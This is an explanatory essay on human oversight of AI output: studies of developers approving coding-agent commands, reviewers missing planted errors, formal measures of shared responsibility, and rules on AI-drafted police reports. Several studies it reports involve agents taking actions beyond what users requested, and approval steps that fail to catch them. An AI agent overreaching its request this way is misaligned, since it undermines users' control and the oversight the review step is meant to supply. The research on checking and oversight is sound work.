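Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit could explain the drop, but so could fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the drop could also reflect differences between testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

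The trial is strong evidence that these testers were barely checking, but it doesn't fairly compare them with auto mode, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either would have blocked. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous and auto mode stops 27 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the safe commands, it causes about ten false alarms. If it blocks 20%, it causes 194, and developers might well switch it off. One company that uses auto mode reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes.

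The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. A developer with customer records on the same machine would probably read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind that auto mode is designed to block. An ordinary-looking command that does something the user didn't want might be harder for software to recognise.

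In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action themselves blocked roughly 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer blocked roughly 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were few actions to review, and more than a third of them exceeded the request. Any of these conditions could explain why people caught more than Anthropic's testers did.

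### Programmers who check and still miss the error

Inattention only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided checks did not detect. They had told participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

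Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. The researchers traced how far they got in each one:

| Furthest point reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
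| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. To catch the error, a participant had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

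In 37 of the 43 failures, participants did more checking than the required minimum. Many of the general checks may also have been habit, but in at least 14 of the failures the participant had tested something specific to the task. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

Those who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, which a keystroke log would record as gaps.

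Reviewers can do badly even when finding errors is their only task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

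This study measured false alarms as well as misses, so its rates can be used to estimate what such a review would achieve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assertions are wrong. At these rates, programmers would approve 666 of the 900 correct assertions and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7% of the approved assertions would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the programmers would have rejected 234 correct ones. The assertions in the test were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older models, so wrong assertions may be rarer or easier to spot in practice.

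Planted errors can also test whether a high acceptance rate indicates poor checking. Hutchison and colleagues planted wrong lines among the suggestions they showed 55 students, such as code that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Part of this correlation arises because the acceptance rate includes the planted lines. Still, better suggestions alone don't explain why these students accepted more than their classmates. Students who looked at suggestions longer tended to miss fewer of the planted errors, but that correlation was much weaker (−0.26).

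Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often. A developer can reread approved code later, but a command may delete data without leaving any trace in the code. A team that tests only its code reviews would not detect careless approval of actions.

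### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are a family of remedies that interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion, for example by delaying the advice or requiring users to record their own answer before they see it. In the standard reference, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

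Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias from AI recommendations. The methods worked worst for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who most need help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

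Recording people's answers before they see advice at least shows when the advice changes their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise theirs. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the other side of a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

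The 38 reversals are about 7% of the 560 assessments, a low rate compared with the physicians' results. The rate must be higher among cases with wrong advice, because the 560 also include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, and in those its advice could not have led anyone to abandon a right answer.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on longer work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

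The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so no set of questions clearly beat having none. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after adjustment for individual differences, its odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower than the control group's. The paper recommends questions about assumptions, but its results point in opposite directions and so support that advice only weakly. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

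The questions did not measurably increase mental workload, but they take time. A clerk who has to answer two before every message will probably learn to answer them without thinking.

### Marking doubtful passages

Another approach directs attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a display that colours each word by how uncertain the model was when it wrote it. The display averages the log probabilities of the pieces that make up a word, converts the average back into a probability, and subtracts that from 1. If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the converted average is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. Darker red means higher uncertainty, and readers can hide the colour below a threshold they choose.

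This score is a form of surprisal, and a model can assign high probability to a false statement. Outdated vaccination advice might get hardly any colour because it appeared so often in the training data. The ketoacidosis draft poses a more basic problem, because its main fault was a missing urgent warning and the software can only colour text that is present.

Long texts also contain many separate claims. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers who can't check everything have to manage uncertainty signals scattered across the whole response. A reader who sees thirty words marked red as uncertain may not check any of them.

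Explanations have a similar weakness. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments describing what an assertion did brought no overall improvement. Poor comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with good ones, yet raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance.

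### Showing consequences and asking less often

Some errors don't show in an agent's request for approval. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine unless the user knows the file contains every invoice.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting requests. Each of 80 volunteers saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

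| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

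Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The drawbacks look larger when bad requests are rare. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, moving from the short description to the last version would stop about nine more of them. It would also make reviewers refuse about 57 more good requests and, based on the median times, work nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for test runs. The estimate is probably optimistic, because people who expect half of requests to be bad are likely to read more closely than people who see one bad request in 33.

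The obvious way to make careful prompts practical is to use fewer of them. In Yan's study, a third group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

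People who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than people who approved every action individually. The rules themselves allowed few of these actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They may have assumed that anything still reaching them after they set rules was probably all right, but the study didn't test this.

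Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee that users pay closer attention to the ones that remain. Asking users to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of prompts, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But nobody planted errors in those plans, so we can't tell from the rejections whether users catch flawed plans.

### Practice with planted errors

Planted errors can also serve as training. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often when they did. Familiarity with the setup may account for part of the gain.

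The effect of a single warning seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the decline Anthropic saw over long runs of prompts.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gives students feedback as they find and repair them. The lamp shop could do something similar by occasionally adding an unauthorised refund to a drafted reply and stopping the message if the clerk tries to send it. The manager would get a catch rate, and the clerks would have a reason to keep reading the drafts. The shop would also need to count how often clerks delete refunds that the policy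 allows, because a clerk who has learned to distrust every refund would pass the test but still send customers the wrong answer.

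## Formal measures of responsibility for a joint decision

Catch rates measure how well people check a model's suggestions, but not how much of a joint decision came from the person. Several researchers have tried to quantify that. Most of their measures estimate causal responsibility, and some also depend on what each party knew or should have known.

### Entropy and the person's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) based their measure on entropy, the average surprisal of an uncertain outcome. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. An outcome that goes one way 97% of the time has only about 0.19 bits because it is easy to predict.

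Suppose a system makes a proposal, Y, and a person then makes the final choice, X. The person's share of causal responsibility is

H(X|Y)/H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)]/H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the choice, H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the choice and the proposal, and H(X|Y) is the entropy left in the choice once the proposal is known. The share is the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that the system's proposal doesn't explain. Under the model's assumption that nothing else adds noise, this whole remainder is the person's contribution.

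If the lamp shop's tool proposes either a refund or a replacement for each complaint, equally often, each proposal has an entropy of one bit. The clerk makes the final decision, but if the clerk always accepts the proposal, the proposal determines the choice and the clerk's share of responsibility is zero.

If the clerk overrides 3% of the proposals at random, the four combinations of proposal and choice have probabilities of 48.5%, 48.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%, so H(X,Y) = 1.194 bits. The choices are still split evenly, so H(X) is one bit. The share is (1.194 − 1)/1 = 0.194, or about 19%.

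| How the clerk decides | Clerk's share |
|---|---|
| Accepts every proposal | 0% |
| Overrides a random 3% | 19% |
| Overrides 3%, all of them wrong and split evenly between refunds and replacements | 19% |
| Does the opposite of every proposal | 0% |
| Ignores the proposals and tosses a coin | 100% |

The measure responds to variation, not judgement. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) similarly describes it as depending on "the variability introduced by the human". The likelihood score for prompts has a similar flaw, because random identifiers raise it without changing an article's substance.

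A clerk who works out every answer independently and always agrees with the tool also gets zero, because the formula credits the person only for choices that the tool's proposals don't predict. It therefore can't distinguish a clerk whose prior intent matched the suggestion from one who never looked at the complaint.

The result also depends on what counts as the outcome, even when the person's behavior is exactly the same. Suppose a developer refuses a random 3% of a coding agent's commands. If the outcome is only "approved" or "refused", the agent's proposal is always the same ("run this"), so it explains none of the variation and the developer's share is 100%. If the outcome is which command runs, and the agent picks from 1,024 equally likely commands, the agent's choice adds almost ten bits and the developer's share is about 2%.

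### Why a better system leaves the person less to add

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They describe how well the system and the operator can each tell targets from non-targets by sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between how a typical target and a typical non-target appear to each of them. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the system is, has independent information and values the outcomes as the system's designers do.

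Under these assumptions, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and almost to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. A rational operator defers to a much better system, and the more the operator defers, the better the system's output predicts the decision. The operator's share is roughly 40–60% when both are equally good, and 60–80% when both are equally poor, because a poor system's advice helps little even when the operator is poor too.

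The operator's share of responsibility rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes matter most. For example, an operator who is much more worried about hitting civilians than the designers were has a reason to overrule even a very accurate system.

The model gives the same share of responsibility whether an operator must approve each action or can only veto it, because the information is the same in both cases. This seems doubtful as a description of real behaviour, because programmers treat permission prompts and inline suggestions so differently. The model also leaves out time and effort and assumes that people's habits stay stable.

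It also needs a fixed list of options with known probabilities, which exists for a choice between a refund and a replacement but not for writing a letter. Douer and Meyer (2019) acknowledge in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that mixed-initiative systems are a particularly hard case, because the system's proposals can give the person new ideas.

### Testing the model with students

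That second study tested the model's predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so the students couldn't be sure from height alone. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

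Each student worked with two systems, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%. The researchers also varied how much the heights overlapped, so that half of the students could in principle do about as well alone as the better system, and the other half about as well as the worse one. Students did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then answered questions about how much they had contributed.

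| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's prediction was far off only for weak students with a strong system. Their share of responsibility was much larger than the model's optimum because they overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. This made them less accurate than the system alone.

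The students' average ratings correlated strongly (0.94) with their average measured shares across the six conditions in this experiment and a follow-up. People may therefore judge their overall reliance on a system better than they remember the source of a particular idea. But these students answered right after the trials, and their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

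In the follow-up, 30 more students worked with rectangles that were hard to tell apart. One system was as sensitive as the strong system above but set to be very cautious, so it flagged about 80% of the items, and only about half of the flagged items were defective. The students' measured share was 85% with this system, compared with 43% with the ordinary version. The person's share therefore increased when the person and the system disagreed about which errors matter, as the model predicts.

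Douer and Meyer conclude that a person aided by a far better system will contribute little, even if formally in charge. But the weak students' measured shares of 46% and 43% are not small, so the experiments better support the qualified claim that such a person has little *useful* to add.

The task also gave people no information that was unavailable to the system. A clerk who heard this morning that the owner had stopped all refunds could improve on the output of even an excellent drafting tool. Douer and Meyer's model allows for this, since independent information can raise the person's share of responsibility.

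### Judging one decision after the fact

The ResQu share describes a long run of decisions, so nobody can compute it for a single refund that went wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's action was given all the information they had.

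In one example, an alert system warns a person of a problem that is present in 20% of cases. The probability that the problem is real is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% when the two are combined correctly. The person dismisses the alert, but the problem turns out to be real.

The information measure compares the combined estimate with the system's and the person's. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or almost 80%, because the combined estimate is much closer to the person's.

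To measure reasonableness, Douer and Meyer value a correct decision at 10, acting on a false alert at −10 and missing a real problem at −20. With an 8% chance of a real problem, dismissing the alert has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it −8.4. They then subtract the best action's expected value from each action's own and raise e to the result. Dismissing the alert was the best action, so it scores e⁰ = 1, although it ended badly. Acting on it would have scored e⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero.

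This improves on judging people by results, but the reasonableness score changes with the units. If someone writes the same values in tens (1, −1 and −2), the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 1.6, and acting on the alert scores 0.20 instead of zero. The decision hasn't changed, so only the ranking of the actions means much.

The information measure also assumes that people make the best use of what they know. A clerk who knows the refund policy but sends the model's sentence without reading it would get credit for knowledge that didn't affect the decision.

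### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Another approach is to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from the variables that influence it. To represent a different action, they change the relevant equation and recalculate the rest. An action's blameworthiness relative to a particular alternative is how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome, or zero if it doesn't raise it.

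Suppose 10% of the model's drafts promise a refund the shop doesn't allow, and a clerk who reads the drafts catches half of these. The chance of sending a bad promise is 10% if the clerk sends every draft unread and 5% if the clerk reads them first, so the blameworthiness of not reading is the difference, 0.05. Qi and colleagues also allow a discount for actions that save time or money, which could apply to a clerk who skips the reading because the shop wants fast replies.

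One way to assess responsibility for a single error is to ask whether human involvement would have prevented it and whether the AI should have requested that involvement. A test of this approach on chest X-rays used a system that diagnoses pneumonia when it is confident and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The system made 158 errors.

| What happened | Errors | Whom Qi and colleagues hold responsible |
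|---|---|---|
| The AI referred the case and the doctor got it wrong | 2 | The doctor |
| The AI decided alone, and the doctor would have been wrong too | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |
| The AI decided alone, and the doctor would have been right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |

Referring the 83 error cases to a human would have changed nothing, so under a purely causal test the missing referrals would carry no responsibility. Qi and colleagues assign responsibility anyway, because they hold that a trustworthy system should consider asking for help when a human might prevent a bad outcome. Here their method applies a standard of conduct in addition to measuring causes.

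The "doctor" in this test was a second, stronger AI model, so the results show how the accounting works but not how physicians would behave. A real physician might be swayed by the first model's output. Naming the AI as a responsible party is also awkward if, as Porter and colleagues hold, AI systems can't bear moral responsibility. Its share of the responsibility would then have to fall on the people who built or deployed it.

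### Why the shares need not add up to one

If a model suggests a forbidden refund and a lamp shop's clerk approves the suggestion without reading it, the promise of a refund depends fully on each of them. The shop would not have made the promise if the model had not suggested it or if the clerk had not approved it.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a change by that party alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any single vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

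Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, applies the measure to a forest fire. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either would have been enough and both occur, each has a degree of 1/2. The refund, like the fire in wet wood, needed both of its causes, so the suggestion and the careless approval each have a degree of 1. Their degrees add up to 2, just as those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6.

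Adding a reviewer can lower a careless reviewer's degree of responsibility. Suppose two clerks see each draft, either can release it, and both approve the bad one unread. The outcome would have depended on one clerk only if the other had refused, so each clerk's degree drops to 1/2. Each was as careless as the single clerk, but has a smaller degree because a colleague was careless too. If the shop requires both approvals, each clerk's degree returns to 1.

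The shares can also add up to less than 100%. If the clerk and the model always reach the same answer independently, the clerk's ResQu share is zero, and so is the model's by the same formula. Subtracting a person's share from 100% therefore doesn't give the system's contribution, because the remainder includes whatever both would have supplied.

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that it is a common mistake to expect people's shares of responsibility for an outcome to add up to a fixed total. How responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and how the two are related. It doesn't depend on how responsible anyone else is, so finding a second culprit doesn't make the first less guilty.

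Compensation is different because the payments should add up to the loss. If the customer loses $100, some rule has to divide that $100 among the parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents. The rule counts only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm and makes each one's weight proportional to its causal contribution. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't, so the weights add up to one.

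But they do so partly by definition, since the institutions' share is whatever the other parties leave. With two equal contributors, the stated conditions would allow either 50% each and nothing for the institutions, or 30% each and 40% for the institutions, so someone still has to decide how much responsibility the institutions bear.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

These measures bear on an older dispute about who can fairly be blamed when automated systems do harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they could predict and control what it did. They may be unable to do either when its behaviour comes from what it has learned, and the machine itself isn't a fitting target for blame.

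Douer and Meyer use the same term for a different problem, the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and intelligent systems. A good formula might solve their problem but not Matthias's, because knowing that an operator contributed 12% doesn't settle whether the operator, or anyone else, deserves blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator blamed for an automated system's failures to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control.

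Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, and Elish that the wrong person will be held responsible. The two problems can occur together, because when a failure is hard to trace to a designer's decision, the person who operated the system is still easy to find.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) is a small study of a cheese factory where the operator gets an alert that a milk tank is empty and presses a button to flush it with detergent. About 99.98% of these alerts are correct. Even when the operator suspects that a tank still has milk in it, the alert is correct about 99.8% of the time. Flushing a full tank by mistake costs about 5,000 shekels on average and a needless inspection costs 750, so the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a ResQu share of zero.

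The researchers described an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, and asked five people at the factory who was responsible. The control-room operator thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held that operator fully or almost fully responsible. In another version, the operator doubted a correct alert and lost 15 minutes checking the tank. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay, so an operator at this factory could be blamed for either trusting or questioning an alert.

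The study is anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues say, because it had only one person in each job. Their figure of zero is also less objective than it looks, because they compared only flushing the tank and inspecting it. In the first incident, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room, and he or she complained that the operator could have called to ask. A call would have cost far less than an inspection. If the model included that option, obeying at once might no longer be the best choice.

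### Answering for the approval and for its design

One reply to Matthias is that people can be answerable for approving something without checking it, even if they couldn't have predicted its content. The clerk can't predict what the model will write, but knows that its drafts sometimes promise things the shop doesn't offer. If the clerk sends a draft unread, they take a foreseeable risk and can fairly be asked to explain that choice.

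Halpern defines a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible when it acted. In his example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A clerk who believes that 5% of drafts contain a forbidden promise has a degree of blame of 0.05 for sending a draft unread. If the manager had circulated a warning, so that the clerk should have known the true figure was 20%, the degree becomes 0.20. Halpern notes that legal arguments may depend more on what someone should have known than on what they knew. Hu, Huang and colleagues explicitly adopt that standard so that nobody can escape responsibility by staying ignorant.

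This reply has limits, because sending a draft unread can be sensible if bad drafts are rare and harmless enough. Suppose sending a draft with a bad promise costs the shop 50 times as much as reading a draft, and reading always catches the promise. Sending every draft unread then costs half as much on average as reading them all if 1% of drafts are bad, but five times as much if 10% are.

The blameworthiness of skipping a check also depends on how often checking catches errors. In Biro and colleagues' test, physicians who reviewed AI drafts missed about two thirds of the faulty ones. If reviewers catch a faulty draft only a third of the time, the blameworthiness of sending one unread, compared with reading it as a typical reviewer would, is about a third. Missing a well-hidden error does not make a careful reviewer's approval careless.

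In these cases, duties can fall on whoever designed the approval step. The designer decides how many drafts a clerk sees in an hour, what the screen shows, and whether the clerk can look up the refund policy. The designer can also find out in advance whether reviewers catch anything. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. A shop that requires clerks to check every promise but won't let them delay a message puts them in this bind.

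A designer might object that the clerk's later decision broke the causal chain. In a legal example Halpern discusses, Anne carelessly spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is still a cause of the fire, but if he sets it alight on purpose, the law may no longer treat her as one. By analogy, the shop's designers have a fairly good excuse if the clerk knowingly sends a forbidden refund, but not if the clerk is skimming the two-hundredth draft of the day, because they should have expected that.

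Blaming the designers doesn't excuse the clerk either, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If the shop built a checking step that nobody could carry out properly, and the clerk didn't even try, each can be held responsible for the whole broken promise.

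## Laws and rules that assign responsibility for mixed work

Police departments, copyright offices and software projects have to decide who is responsible for mixed work, or who owns it, even when nobody can measure how much the person and the model each contributed. They use roughly three methods. California requires police departments to keep the AI's first draft so that others can compare it with the officer's final report. The US Copyright Office lets people claim copyright only in the parts of a work that a human created. Linux kernel developers hold one person responsible for a whole contribution, including anything a model wrote.

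California's rule and the Copyright Office's both require some way of telling the contributions apart. The kernel developers' rule doesn't.

### From body-camera audio to a police report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report can shape decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains, so it can matter a great deal whether a sentence such as "he made a threatening gesture" came from the officer or from software.

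The most popular drafting tool in the United States is Draft One, made by Axon, which is also the largest supplier of police body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects the recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest. They also choose a length, from about 200 to 800 words.
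3. Draft One analyses the transcripts and suggests details to add. The officer can type or dictate these, along with any other notes.
4. A language model turns all this into a narrative, written in the first person by default. It leaves bracketed placeholders where the audio lacks information.
5. The officer inserts the narrative into a report and edits it. Before submitting it, they type their name under a statement that they have reviewed it and that it matches their recollection.

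The model works from what people said, not from the video. If a draft mentions a gesture, it came from speech on the recording, the officer's notes, or the model's inference. Some officers may not be able to check the footage, because by default a newly created user role in Axon's system can read transcripts but can't play recordings.

Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but departments can turn it on for both. They can also turn on two features meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. These sentences are much easier to spot than the errors researchers planted for physicians and programmers.

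In January 2026, news outlets reported that an AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest error the technology can make, since nobody would approve it. The article's greater concern is a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he only reached "toward" it.

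The other feature requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10% requirement in a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word paragraph, without correcting anything.

Supervisors are supposed to provide another check. In a blind test that SmarterArticles describes, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues asked 92 people who approve police reports professionally to assess 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The reviewers identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance, but they rated them as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. ACLU of Oregon quotes Adams as calling this the finding that matters. The result reflects ratings rather than a count of errors, but it suggests that supervisors can sense a problem without being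 able to trace it to the software.

### Drafts that disappeared

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the Draft One window. The company's product manager for generative AI had said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

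Another Axon executive defended the design by comparing it to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft they type. EFF replied that a word processor involves one author and Draft One involves two parties. EFF has the better argument, because an officer's earlier drafts show how the officer's wording changed, while the machine's draft can show that a statement didn't start with the officer.

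The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the officer wrote and which Draft One generated. Some departments couldn't even list the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 because its reports carried a disclosure that mentioned Draft One.

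EFF's main worry was about testimony. It argued that an officer whose story in court differs from the report can say "the AI wrote that and I didn't edit well enough," which makes a suspected lie look like carelessness, a much less serious matter. Without the AI's draft, it is very hard to prove the officer wrong, and an honest officer can't prove that the excuse is true. The officer's recollection is weak evidence in either case, because people have poor memory for the source of ideas they took from a chatbot and reworded.

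Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) goes further and argues that officers who don't write their own reports can't claim the statements as their own under oath. This seems too strong, because people often sign statements that a lawyer drafted, and they can swear to the contents if they have checked them against their memory. The harder problem is that officers read Draft One's account before they sign, and it may influence what they remember. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, the suggestions shifted even people's reports of what they had thought beforehand.

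### California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, adds four requirements for police reports that officers write fully or partly with AI:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". This can appear on each page or in the body of the text.
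- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".
- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, the department must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage it drew on, if any.

The bill was stricter at first. The original version would have required departments to keep every draft, according to the California Legislature's summary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) analyses the June 2025 version, which required departments to keep only the first draft but still required the disclosure on every page. California's public defenders sponsored the bill, and organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it.

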